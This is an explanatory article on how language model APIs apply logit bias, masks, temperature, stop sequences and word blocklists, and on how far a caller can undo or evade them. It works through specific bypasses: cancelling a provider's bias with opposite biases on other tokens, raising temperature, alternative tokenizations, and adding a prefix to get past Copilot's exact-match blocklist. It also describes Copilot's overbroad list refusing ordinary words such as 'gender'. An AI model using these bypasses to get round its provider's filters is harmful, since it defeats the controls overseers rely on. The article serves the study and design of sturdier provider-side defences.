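# Token-level safety controls in language model APIs and what callers can undo

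## How a model API picks its words and who can change the choice

A language model API (application programming interface) is a service that accepts text from another program, runs a language model on it and returns the text the model generates. Companies sell access to their models this way, and open-source programs let anyone offer the same kind of service from their own machines. A request can also include settings that change how the server picks the next word. One setting bans particular words, another ends the answer when a given phrase appears, and another makes the word choice more random.

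Developers use these settings mostly to control style, format and cost, but some safety controls also rely on them. For example, a developer who wants to keep a slur out of a chatbot's answers can ban it in every request. Whoever writes the requests can remove the ban, so its value depends on who that is.

### One step of generation

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model identifies each token by a number. The server first splits the incoming text into tokens. llama.cpp's *README.md*, the guide to an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, shows a greeting split into "Hello", " world" and "!". The space is part of the second token. For most models, "time" and " time" are therefore different tokens, and anyone who wants to ban the word has to ban both. Some characters need several tokens. The letter "á", for example,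 takes two on one very small model. A chat arrives as a list of messages, so chat services also use a fixed pattern, called a chat template, to turn the list into the single token sequence the model reads.

The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. Suppose the text so far is "Once upon a" and, to keep the sums small, that the vocabulary has only three tokens: " time" with a logit of 5, " midnight" with 2 and " hill" with 1. (The numbers are invented.)

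At this point the server can edit the scores. A logit bias is a number the server adds to a token's logit to make that token more or less likely. A mask sets the token's probability to exactly zero, whatever its logit, usually by replacing the logit with minus infinity. A large negative bias and a mask look the same to a caller, although a second bias can cancel the first but not a mask that stays in place.

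Next the server turns logits into probabilities. It divides each logit *z* by the temperature *T* and applies the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division by the sum makes the results add up to one. For the three-token vocabulary the formula gives these probabilities:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
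| " time" | 5 | 99.72% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| " midnight" | 2 | 0.25% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| " hill" | 1 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

Temperature changes the gaps between tokens' probabilities but never their ranking. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes the unlikely token " hill" about six times as probable. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, picks the highest-scoring token whenever the temperature is below 0.00001. This is called greedy decoding.

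Most servers also discard the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach p. The server then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and draws one token at random according to them.

The server then checks whether to stop. Generation ends if the model has produced its special end token, the answer has reached its length limit, or the output contains a stop sequence, which is a string specified in the request. Otherwise, the server appends the new token to the sequence and the model scores the vocabulary again. The server converts the tokens back into text for the reader, and it has to do some of this during generation because a stop sequence is a string and may span several tokens.

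The order of the middle steps varies between servers. vLLM applies the list of allowed tokens, then banned words, logit biases, penalties for repetition, temperature, and finally top-k and top-p. By default, llama.cpp applies top-k and top-p before temperature, which comes last, according to the manual Debian published in August 2026. Google Cloud says its models also apply top-K first, then top-P, then draw a token using temperature.

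The order in which a server applies temperature and top-p can change which token it picks. With the same three tokens, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8, applying temperature first gives " time" a probability of 73.6%. That falls short of 0.8, so " midnight" also survives the cut and is drawn about 18% of the time. If top-p comes first, " time" already has 93.6% and is the only token left, so temperature has no effect. Two servers with identical settings can therefore behave quite differently, and a finding about how a given temperature affects a model on one server may not hold on another. On llama.cpp, the caller can choose the order through a request field called "samplers", which lists the steps to apply. llama.cpp skips any step that isn't listed.

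### What a request looks like

The following request asks for the end of a sentence and forbids the obvious answer.

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user", "content": "Finish the sentence: Once upon a"}
  ],
  "logit_bias": {"2435": -100, "640": -100},
  "stop": ["\n"],
  "temperature": 0.8,
  "logprobs": true,
  "response_format": {"type": "text"}
}
```

The field names come from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for an interface that many other servers copy. The "logit_bias" field pairs token numbers with values between -100 and 100, and the server adds each value to the matching logit before it samples. OpenAI writes that values at the two ends "should result in a ban or exclusive selection", which is not a guarantee.

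In a help article, OpenAI bans "time" (token 2435) and " time" (token 640) on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by giving both tokens a bias of -100. The model then continued "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary". A model that numbers its tokens differently would need different entries, and the old ones would affect unrelated words.

The "stop" field takes up to four strings. Here the only one is a line break, so the answer ends after one line. The server omits the stop sequence from the returned text. "Temperature" can range from 0 to 2 on this interface.

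Setting "logprobs" to true makes the server return the log probability of each token it produced. A companion field lets the caller also request up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. The meaning of these figures depends on the server. By default, vLLM computes them from the raw logits, before applying any mask, bias or temperature, so a token banned in the request can still appear at the top of the list.

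The last field, "response_format", specifies plain text. A caller can instead supply a JSON schema, which describes the data fields the answer must have. This turns on structured output, in which the server, at each step, masks every token that would break the format. The caller can therefore design their own mask, within any limits the provider sets on schemas.

Servers differ in which request fields they accept. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* adds fields for banning words and for limiting output to a list of allowed tokens, whereas OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint* lists logit bias as unsupported. Google's backend ignores temperature, top-k and top-p for one recent model, according to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. If a request omits a field, the server uses a default. vLLM takes some of its defaults from a file that the model's creator publishes with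 the model. A caller can override a cautious default temperature by sending a higher one, unless the server refuses or ignores the caller's value.

### Who writes the request

A model API usually involves three parties. The provider runs the model, the developer builds an application on it, such as a customer service bot, and the end user types into that application. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier for each of their users, which helps it detect people who break its usage policies through somebody else's application. The caller is whoever composes the API request, usually the developer but sometimes the end user. A hobbyist who runs llama.cpp at home fills all of these roles.

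Suppose a developer runs a website that writes bedtime stories and is tired of stories that open with "Once upon a time". The developer's own server adds the two bans shown above to every request before sending it to the provider. An end user of the site sees a chat box. Whatever they type becomes the content of a message, and text inside a message cannot alter the "logit_bias" field, so the two tokens stay banned however politely or insistently the user asks for them. (The model might still spell the word from smaller pieces. That is a gap in what the ban covers, and it exists no matter who controls the ban.)

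The developer can remove the ban by deleting one line. That is fine if the ban only served the developer's taste. It would be a problem if the provider relied on the ban to keep something dangerous out of the output, because the provider's server would receive an ordinary request with no sign that the ban was missing.

Suppose the developer takes a shortcut and has the web page in the user's browser assemble the entire request, while the developer's server only adds the secret key used for billing and forwards it. The end user is now effectively the caller and can avoid the ban, without any change to the model, by sending the request without the "logit_bias" field or with other values in it.

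### The same mistake in ordinary web software

Security engineers call this "client-side enforcement of server-side security". It is entry *CWE-602* in a catalogue of common software weaknesses kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. In web terms, the client is the program that sends requests, typically a browser, and the server is the machine that answers them. The weakness arises when a server relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. Whoever controls the client can change how it behaves or remove the mechanism.

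In the textbook case, an online shop stores an item's price in a hidden field of the order form. The browser sends the price back with the order, and the shop charges whatever price it receives, so a customer can edit the field to choose what they pay. GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a real case of the same type under CWE-602. A prize-game plugin for websites let the visitor's browser send the number of the prize the visitor had won, and didn't check it, so visitors could change the number and always take the most valuable prize.

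MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. The shop should look up the price in its own records. MITRE still considers client-side checks useful because they give honest users quick feedback, and because a request that a working client would not have sent can alert the server to an attack.

A logit bias is more like the hidden price than a check that runs in the browser, because the provider's server correctly applies the bias but takes its value from the request. A request to a model often crosses two boundaries, from browser to application and from application to provider, and the same ban can be secure at only one of them. If the developer's server adds the bedtime-story ban, the end user can't change it but the developer can. The term "server-side" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whose server. Here it means a control whose settings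 no field in the request to the provider can change.

### Training, request settings and server checks

Token bans, stop sequences and temperature are request settings, and they are only part of what keeps a deployed model from producing harmful text. Providers also train models to decline certain requests and can run their own checks on inputs and outputs.

Trained behaviour is part of the model, and no request field deletes it. But the model still generates a refusal as tokens. The refusal begins because the model gives a high logit to a token that opens one, and the API then applies the same biases, temperature and truncation to that logit as it did to " time" in the example. A caller who cannot change the training may still be able to change how often the output follows it. The softmax formula shows that this is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how often it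 happens, on which models and by how much.

Checks that run on the server include masks that the provider fixes in advance and output classifiers, which are separate models or probes that judge the generated text and can stop it. These checks do not depend on the caller's sampling settings, though they can misjudge the text. The caller can still control whether some server-side checks run. For example, OpenAI offers an optional "moderation" field that configures a check on both the input and the output. OpenAI's servers perform this check only if the caller requests it. A developer who wants to screen an application's output may find this useful, but it is a weak safeguard against the developer, who can leave it out. OpenAI may also run other checks regardless of the request.

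Token-level controls raise three questions for anyone who relies on them. How much of such a control can a caller undo, and does a ban have any remaining effect once it is removed or outweighed? Which other controls have the same weakness, given that refusals, special tokens, chat templates and output formats all pass through the same loop? And which provider-side designs still work when the caller is trying to get around them?

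## What a logit bias can block and what another bias can undo

A logit bias multiplies a token's odds by a fixed factor, so we can calculate how strongly a given bias suppresses a token and how large a second bias must be to bring the token back.

### The arithmetic of a single bias

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A token with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, or three to one.

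At a temperature of 1, softmax gives a token with logit z the probability

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + R)

where R is the sum of exp(logit) over all the other tokens. The chance of getting some other token is R / (exp(z) + R). Dividing p by this chance cancels the shared denominator and leaves

odds = exp(z) / R

Suppose the server adds a bias b to this token's logit and changes nothing else. R stays the same, and exp(z + b) equals exp(b) × exp(z), so

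new odds = exp(b) × old odds

A bias of −1 reduces a token's odds to 37% of their original value, and a bias of −5 reduces them to 0.67%. A bias of +5 multiplies the odds by about 148.

In this example, a recipe site's text so far is "Heat the oil in a", and the vocabulary has three tokens with invented logits. The cook owns no pot, so the request applies a bias of −5 to " pot".

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit with the bias | Probability with the bias |
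|---|---|---|---|---|
| " pot" | 4 | 0.705 | −1 | 0.016 |
| " pan" | 3 | 0.259 | 3 | 0.867 |
| " wok" | 1 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.117 |

The odds of " pot" fall from 2.39 to 0.016. The other two tokens gain the probability that " pot" loses in proportion to their original probabilities, so " pan" is still 7.4 times as likely as " wok". If the server then adds a second bias of +5 to " pot", its logit returns to 4 and its probability to 0.705, and the output is the same as if neither bias had been applied.

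Figures published by Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, allow a check on a real model. For its blog post *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, Latitude asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for the capital of France and printed the log probabilities, which at that time reflected the bias. A bias of −1 lowered the probability of the token " Paris" from 0.413 to 0.201. Its odds therefore fell from 0.70 to 0.25, a factor of 0.357, where the formula predicts 0.368. The four other listed tokens should each have gained 0.30 in log probability, and they gained between 0.26 and 0.31. Small numerical differences between runs could explain the discrepancies.

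Latitude ran this test with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). Before the bias, " Paris" led the runner-up by 1.15. A bias of −1 cut the lead to 0.12, and GPT-3 still answered " Paris". Under greedy decoding, a bias has no visible effect until it exceeds the token's lead, and then it changes the choice every time. In the recipe example, the threshold is 1, the gap between " pot" and " pan". *Logits Processors*, a design document for the model server vLLM, describes a related optimization. When every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, vLLM skips only the adjustments that can never change which token scores highest.

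With a bias of −10, GPT-3 switched to lowercase " paris". When Latitude also suppressed the start of that spelling, GPT-3 wrote "France is a country". A negative bias only shifts probability from one token to the others, so the next candidate may not be a better answer.

The formula also explains why OpenAI had to try different values to get the word "microwave" into recipes. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and a bias of 10 produced it too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. If the word starts at one chance in 10,000 at some point in the text, a bias of 1 raises that to less than 3 in 10,000, a bias of 5 to 1.5%, and a bias of 10 to 69%. In another model, the word might start at one chance in 100, and a bias of 5 would then raise it to 60%, which is a good reason for OpenAI's warning that the exact effect varies from model to model.

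### How close −100 comes to a ban

A bias of −5 makes a token rare, but the token may still appear in a long text. If a story has 100 separate places like the one in the recipe example, and " pot" has a probability of 0.016 at each, it has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once. Lowering the probability at each place to less than one in a million takes a bias of about −15.

The lowest bias that OpenAI accepts, −100, multiplies a token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a token with ordinary competition from other tokens will never appear in practice. *Logit bias*, a guide from another model provider, AI21, shows the effect. AI21's model completed "Life is like" with "a box of chocolates". After a bias of −100 on "a box of", which is a single token in that model's vocabulary, it wrote "riding a bicycle".

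OpenAI writes only that a bias of −100 will "in most cases" block a token. It doesn't list the exceptions, but some are mathematically possible. The bias multiplies the token's odds against the other available tokens by exp(−100), which is tiny but not zero. If something removes every other token, softmax gives the biased token a probability of 1. That could happen when a required output format permits only one continuation.

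### Four ways to combine a server's bias with a caller's

Now suppose the provider, rather than the caller, sets the −5 bias on " pot" in its configuration, and the caller can still send a "logit_bias" field. How much of the token's probability the caller can restore depends on how the server combines the two biases. The table gives the probability of " pot" under four possible rules, at a temperature of 1.

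| Rule | Caller sends no bias | Caller sends +5 for " pot" | Caller sends −5 for " pan" and " wok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's list replaces the server's | 0.016 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| The server adds the two biases | 0.016 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| The server's value for " pot" overrides the caller's | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.705 |
| The server masks " pot" last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the caller's bias list replaces the server's, the server's bias on " pot" is only a default. Any list from the caller removes it, even one that doesn't mention " pot", and the caller can then raise the token's probability well above its original level.

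llama.cpp goes a step further. The person who starts the server can set biases with a start-up option, as llama.cpp explains in its guide. But in *server-task.cpp*, the source file that reads incoming requests, the server empties its list of biases and refills it from the request alone. In the version from early 2026 it does this even when the request has no "logit_bias" field. Judging by that code, a bias set at start-up never reaches these requests, so the top-left figure in the table would be 0.705 instead of 0.016. The same file treats temperature and stop sequences differently and falls back on the operator's values when the request gives none. An operator who had checked that a default stop sequence worked could easily assume that a default bias would work too.

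If the server adds the caller's bias to the provider's, the caller has to send a bias of equal size and opposite sign to cancel the provider's. A caller who doesn't know the provider's number can overshoot, and the token will then appear more often than it would with no bias. If the provider used −100 and let callers send anything up to +100, the caller's maximum would exactly cancel the ban.

A larger number on the server's side would seem to solve this. With −200 on " pot" and a caller limited to +100, " pot" still ends up at −100. But the caller can also send −100 for " pan" and " wok". All three tokens are then 100 below their original logits and " pot" is back at 0.705, because softmax ignores any constant that is added to every logit:

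exp(z + k) / Σ exp(z_j + k) = exp(k) exp(z) / (exp(k) Σ exp(z_j)) = exp(z) / Σ exp(z_j)

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, a property called shift invariance. A caller who can set biases from −100 to +100 can therefore change the gap between two tokens by up to 200, by raising one and lowering the other. A provider that blocks a token by adding a negative bias would need one well below −200 to keep it suppressed. If the provider adds −250, for example, the caller can reduce the effective bias to −50, which still makes the token very unlikely.

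**Override.** A provider might instead lock the entry for " pot", so that the server replaces whatever value the caller sends for that token with −5. (The server has to replace the value because a caller's +5 would cancel an added −5, whichever was added first.) But the caller can still set −5 for " pan" and " wok", which makes the logits −1, −2 and −4. These have the same gaps as 4, 3 and 1, so the probability of " pot" returns to 0.705 even though its own bias remains −5. If the caller sets −100 for the other two tokens, " pot" becomes almost certain.

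If a token's entry is locked at a finite bias, a caller can't change its logit but can still change its probability by biasing other tokens. Forbidding positive biases wouldn't prevent this, since with three tokens, lowering two by 5 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the third by 5. That takes only two entries, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and an API may limit the number of entries. The example therefore shows that a locked entry doesn't guarantee a token's probability, but not how much a caller could change that probability on a particular service.

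A caller can also weaken a locked bias by raising the temperature if the server adds biases before dividing by the temperature, as vLLM does. The server then divides the bias too, so the factor becomes exp(b / T). At a temperature of 2, a bias of −5 counts as −2.5, and the probability of " pot" rises from 0.016 to 0.090. If the server instead added the bias after dividing by the temperature, the probability would be 0.008.

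Masking sets a token's logit to minus infinity. Its softmax numerator is then exp(−∞) = 0, so its probability is zero. Adding a bias of 5 or 100, or dividing by any positive temperature, leaves the logit at minus infinity. Changing the other tokens' logits affects only the denominator, so the masked token's probability stays at zero. No finite bias b can reduce an unmasked token's probability to zero, because exp(b) is always greater than zero.

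The server must apply the mask last because a later step could otherwise overwrite it. In llama.cpp, a bias entry can itself be a mask. According to *server : allow to specify tokens as strings in logit_bias*, a change to the program's code and guide, setting the value to "false" instead of a number ensures that the server never produces the token. No other sampling setting in the request can override this, but the caller can leave "false" out of the next request. If a provider stored its own mask in a list that the server empties for each request, the mask would be lost just as a bias of −1 would.

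A mask can also leave the server with no token to choose. If the server masks " pot" and the caller's required format rules out " pan" and " wok", the softmax formula divides zero by zero, and the server needs a further rule, such as ending the answer or returning an error. With a bias of −100 instead of a mask, " pot" would still be available and the server would produce it.

A finite bias is often better for controlling style. A recipe that needs the word "pot" will still contain it if the token's logit is high enough to outweigh a bias of −5. That makes a finite bias unsuitable for a token that must never appear. Even a mask blocks only the tokens on its list, and most words can be tokenized in more than one way.

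### AI Dungeon's banned words

AI Dungeon, a game that writes a story in response to what the player types, used logit bias to ban words that players had listed as unwanted. Latitude, the game's developer, gives the example of "suddenly", which some players disliked because it tended to come just before their character's death. The software found the three forms of the word that GPT-3 stored as single tokens and gave each a bias of −100 in its requests to OpenAI. At the time, a request could include up to 300 logit bias entries.

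Under this arrangement, Latitude controlled the "logit_bias" field and the player wanted the ban. Latitude, the caller, could remove the ban, but this did no harm because it was applying the ban on the player's behalf. A player who changed their mind could take the word off the list without anyone losing protection.

Latitude used the same field for its safe mode, but its players might well have wanted the banned words. The company kept lists of tokens it considered inappropriate for different kinds of play, chose among them based on the game's settings, and banned some tokens in every mode. As with the bedtime-story ban, only the developer could edit the field, so the bans could restrain players but gave OpenAI no assurance.

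The company later removed the Banned Words feature. AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?*, a help page from around 2024, explains why. Some players had used the feature to avoid subjects that made them uncomfortable, such as witchcraft, but the subjects still came up because a list of tokens doesn't cover a topic. Banning a word could also block harmless words that shared a token with it. The page doesn't list players getting around the bans as a reason for the removal.

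Newer models had also stopped supporting logit bias, so the bans had "zero effect" on them. Other services made similar changes. In mid-2025, for example, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, listed logit bias among the settings its reasoning models didn't support.

AI Dungeon now tells players to describe what they want in plain-language instructions, which the game sends to the model with the story. Unlike a token list, these instructions can cover a whole subject, but the model may not follow them. AI Dungeon also advises players to say what the story should contain, because telling a model to avoid something can backfire.

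### A bias that may have stopped working

A ban set through a request field works only while the server applies that field. In January 2025 a developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, that the field had stopped working for GPT-4o and several related models. The developer had asked whether a carrot is a fruit, with a bias of +100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No", and the model answered "No". If the server had added those biases to the logits, the odds of "Yes" against "No" would have grown by a factor of exp(200), or roughly 10⁸⁷. No plausible difference between the model's original logits could outweigh that, so either the server ignored the field or the test contained a mistake. The discussion ended on January 25 after two replies, and the report remains unconfirmed.

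A few months later, the field did seem to work for another developer. In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a thread on the same forum last active in April 2025, the developer asked GPT-4o mini for the title of a story about a mechanic. The model suggested "Whispers of the Engine Guru". With a bias of −100 on both forms of "Engine", it suggested "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". A single changed title is modest evidence, because these models can give different answers to identical requests.

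One reply in that thread claims that non-default sampling settings often disable the bias, though its writer admits to not knowing when this happens. This might explain the result of the January test, which used unusual values for temperature and top-p. But the request that produced "Wrench Wizard" also used a non-default temperature, 0, and the ban apparently still worked.

If the January report was right, the server accepted the request and returned a normal answer with no error message, so a developer whose application relied on a ban would have learned of the failure only when the banned word appeared. Checking the returned log probabilities might not have helped, because some servers calculate them before applying the bias.

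A more direct check is to give a harmless token a bias of +100. According to the same reply in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, the model should then repeat that token and nothing else. If it writes an ordinary answer, the server is ignoring the bias or the token number is wrong. Developers would need to repeat the check whenever they switch models, since the new model may not support the field.

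## Why stop sequences and word blocklists cover less than they seem to

A mask can prevent a model from generating a token, but developers usually want to block a word, a phrase or a whole subject. Stop sequences and many blocklists therefore match text instead of token IDs. This makes them easier to write and lets them catch some text that a token ban would miss, but it also creates new gaps.

### How a stop sequence works

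After each new token, vLLM checks whether the answer so far contains any of the request's stop strings, and stops generating if it does. The check doesn't change the logits, so the model is as likely to write a stop string as it would be without the check.

Suppose the bedtime-story site sets "The End" as a stop sequence to keep the model from starting a second story. The site also streams its answers, so readers see the text as the model writes it. To avoid showing part of a stop string, vLLM holds back the latest characters, one fewer than the longest stop string contains. "The End" has seven characters, so the server holds back six. When the story has reached "The bear fell asleep. The", the reader sees only "The bear fell aslee". If the next token is " End", the server sends the missing "p.", drops "The End" and finishes. If the next token is " moon", the story continues and the server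 sends the held text a moment later.

The stop strings come from the request, so a caller can remove the control by leaving the field out. nm-vllm, a vLLM variant, uses no stop strings by default, according to its *Sampling Parameters* documentation. llama.cpp falls back to the operator's strings when the field is missing, but a caller can replace them by sending other strings.

Even when the field stays in place, a stop sequence doesn't hold back the text before the match. For example, a book club might run a chatbot about a murder mystery and set the murderer's surname, "Pemberton", as a stop sequence to avoid spoilers. A member asks about the ending, and the model writes "The murderer was the gardener, Mr. Pemberton". The server cuts the surname, but the member still reads "The murderer was the gardener, Mr." With streaming, most of that sentence is on the screen before the model starts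 on the name. Without streaming, the club's software could inspect the answer and discard it, but that would be a separate check from the stop sequence, which only shortens the answer.

A stop sequence can also end an answer by mistake. If the stop sequence is "The End" and the story mentions a book called *The Endless Sea*, the server finds a match in the title and ends the story there. If the story closes with "THE END" instead, generation continues, because an exact comparison is case-sensitive.

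These faults matter little when the stop sequence only controls format. Latitude set a line break as the stop sequence in its sample requests to GPT-3, which kept each answer to one line, but a second line would have been harmless.

### Blocking tokens, text or meaning

A blocklist can act on tokens, on the text they produce or on what the text means.

| The list blocks | Where it acts | What it misses | What it blocks by mistake |
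|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | On the logits, before the server draws a token | Other ways to split or write the word, synonyms | Other words that use the same tokens |
| Strings | On the text, after the server converts the tokens | Altered spellings, other forms of the word, synonyms | Longer words that contain the string, harmless uses |
| Meanings | On the text, usually through a separate model | Harmful text that the model judges harmless | Harmless text that the model judges harmful |

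These gaps exist whether the caller or the provider controls the list.

### Counting the ways to write "time"

The two token numbers that OpenAI used to ban "time" and " time" may be wrong. A user of OpenAI's forum writes in *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* that 2435 and 640 come from the older GPT-3 tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and that the numbers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 1712 and 892. If the user is right, OpenAI's sample request, which names GPT-3.5 Turbo, banned two unrelated tokens and the model could still write "time". The "midnight dreary" reply doesn't show whether the ban worked, because it completes the first line of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and a model could easily do that without a ban.

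Even with the right numbers, the two bans leave many other routes to the word. "Time" has four letters and so three gaps between letters. A tokenization either cuts at a gap or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible splits:

time, t+ime, ti+me, tim+e, t+i+me, t+im+e, ti+m+e, t+i+m+e

A word of n letters can be split into tokens in up to 2^(n−1) ways, or fewer if the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces. So "time" has up to 8 splits, and " time", with its leading space, has up to 16. Each of the four letters can also be capitalized, which gives 16 spellings and up to 16 × (8 + 16) = 384 token sequences that a reader would take for the same word. OpenAI's two bans remove three of them: "time", " time", and a space token followed by "time".

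*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts the splits that a real vocabulary allows. The word "Tokens" has 52 in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Six letters allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes a leading space, which raises the limit to 64. The paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ splits. All splits of a string decode to the same text, so *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) can attribute any difference in a model's output to the split alone.

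Models rarely produce most of these token sequences. A tokenizer has one standard split for each string, and Llama 2 put nearly all the probability on the standard split for "Tokens". The split is less predictable for rare words. Geh and colleagues found that when Google's open model Gemma writes " tongueless", the standard split, " tong" + "uel" + "ess", has a probability of about 47%, while the more natural " tongue" + "less" has 52%. A blocklist built from the tokenizer's output would contain only the less likely split.

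These probabilities also describe models with no ban in place. Suppose a model assigns 98% to " time", 1.9% to other words, and 0.1% to a token that begins a different split of "time". If the server masks " time", the remaining 2% is rescaled to 100%. The model then picks another word 95% of the time and starts to spell the banned word 5% of the time, 50 times as often as before. GPT-3 wrote " paris" this way in Latitude's test, using the tokens " par" and "is".

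A token list can block all eight splits of "time" with four entries, because every split begins with "t", "ti", "tim" or "time". It needs at least four, since no two of the splits time, t+ime, ti+me and tim+e share a piece. But the server would then mask the token "t" everywhere, including in rare words that the model has to spell out letter by letter. Latitude accepted a milder version of this problem. It lowered the chance of the first token in banned words that took several tokens, and acknowledged that this could block acceptable words. AI Dungeon later gave the example of "car", where a ban on the word's token could miss "Car" and also suppress "cartoon" and "scar".

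Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, measured how large such lists become. They had two open models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. For each of 194 Italian cards, one method reduced the forbidden words to their stems (the words without their endings) and masked every token that began with a stem or matched the beginning of one. The average list had 469 tokens out of a vocabulary of 262,145. One card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", and the software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words. It masked 2,171 tokens for that card, including common prepositions and the Italian word for "width".

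### Matching text instead of tokens

A string list needs only one entry to cover all eight splits, because the server checks the text after joining the tokens back into "time". If the comparison ignores case, the same entry covers all 16 spellings. However, it also matches "sometimes", "sentiment" and "centimetre". Matching only whole words avoids this but lets "times" through too.

A string list also can't distinguish between uses of a word. *Banned*, a notice from New York University, describes 1,170 words that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, would not respond to or write. Many were offensive, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A programmer building a table of election results could need several of these words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university who found the list with colleagues, called it "really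 just a list of bad words". He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone.

Copilot stored its blocked words as hashes. A hash function turns a word into a code, and a good one is impractical to reverse. But anyone who has the codes can hash ordinary words the same way and look for matches, so hashing hides a list of common words only from casual readers. If such a list is checked on the user's computer, the user can also change or delete it, which is the client-side mistake described in CWE-602.

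Users of such a product may never learn why it stopped responding. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub, several users complain that the assistant fails around the word "gender". One works in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary data fields. Some guess that a list of banned words is the cause. Another suggests adding a prefix to the word, which would get past a list that matches only exact words.

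### Going back to remove a word

When a server finds a banned string, it can go back to where the string began and let the model try again, instead of ending the answer. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the stock phrases of machine-written fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper". The tool records the tokens and their probabilities, and searches the text for banned patterns after each new token. When it finds one, it returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again.

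This avoids most of the damage that token bans do to other words. Paech and colleagues use the example of "catatonic", which is split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic". A developer who bans the first token to block "catatonic" also bans "cat". Suppose that at some point the model would write "catatonic" 10% of the time, "cat" 40% and a word that starts with some other token 50%.

| Method | "catatonic" | "cat" | Other words |
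|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Mask the token "cat" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rewind and block "cat" at this point | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Remove only "catatonic" and rescale | 0% | 44% | 56% |

Rewinding keeps "cat" but still distorts the output slightly. It moves all of the 10% probability of "catatonic" to words that start with a different token, whereas removing only the banned word would also give "cat" a share.

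In tests on Google's Gemma 3 12B with a list of 8,000 patterns, token bans reduced the writing to repetition and misspellings, and its quality score fell from 68 out of 100 with no ban to 28. With rewinding, every banned pattern was removed and the writing scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model's. Another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring, so human readers might judge the gap differently.

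This method slows generation because the server throws away text it has already generated. Paech and colleagues measured a 69% drop in output per second with 1,000 banned patterns and a 96% drop with 8,000, so the same hardware would need about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. They call these worst-case figures. Few applications need lists this large, and their fast version works through an API in chunks, so it often detects a banned phrase late and discards more text than necessary.

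Streaming also adds a delay, because a server can't take back words that the reader has seen. The server has to hold text until it can no longer be part of a banned string. Under the rule for stop strings, banning "voice barely above a whisper" means holding 27 characters. Antislop can also ban sentence patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y", which might require the server to hold a whole sentence.

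Some settings of the tool deliberately let banned words through. Its ban strength *s* runs from 0 to 1 and changes the first token's probability according to

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but that is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". The sampler is set to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token, and this removes "Mural". "Tapestry" is the only token left, so the tool ignores the violation to avoid rewinding forever.

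At a strength of 0.4, the tool suppressed about 90% of the banned phrases in ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. This is sensible for style, since somebody who asks for an essay on tapestries should get one. A safety blocklist would need the opposite behaviour, because it exists to stop requests for the banned text. It would have to use a strength of 1, which is effectively a hard ban.

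Who controls the tool depends on where it runs. The faster version works with any compatible API that returns the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A developer can therefore run it without the provider's help and switch it off just as easily.

### What models write instead

A model can still express an idea in other words when a caller bans tokens or matches strings. This is useful if a cook has no pot and bans the word "pot" from a recipe generator. OpenAI welcomes the possibility that its generator might suggest a saucepan instead. But if the caller wants to keep out a subject altogether, a substitute word defeats the ban.

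In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) studied substitutes for forbidden words in translation from English to Czech, a language in which most words have many endings. They trained a translation model to read a list of forbidden words along with each sentence. The model avoided the exact listed form of 91% of those words, but 25% appeared in a different grammatical form, so it fully avoided only about two thirds. In one sentence with eight forbidden words, four appeared with other endings and a fifth with a variant spelling. In another, the model put a quotation mark in front of the forbidden word, which changed how the word split into tokens, so the ban no longer matched.

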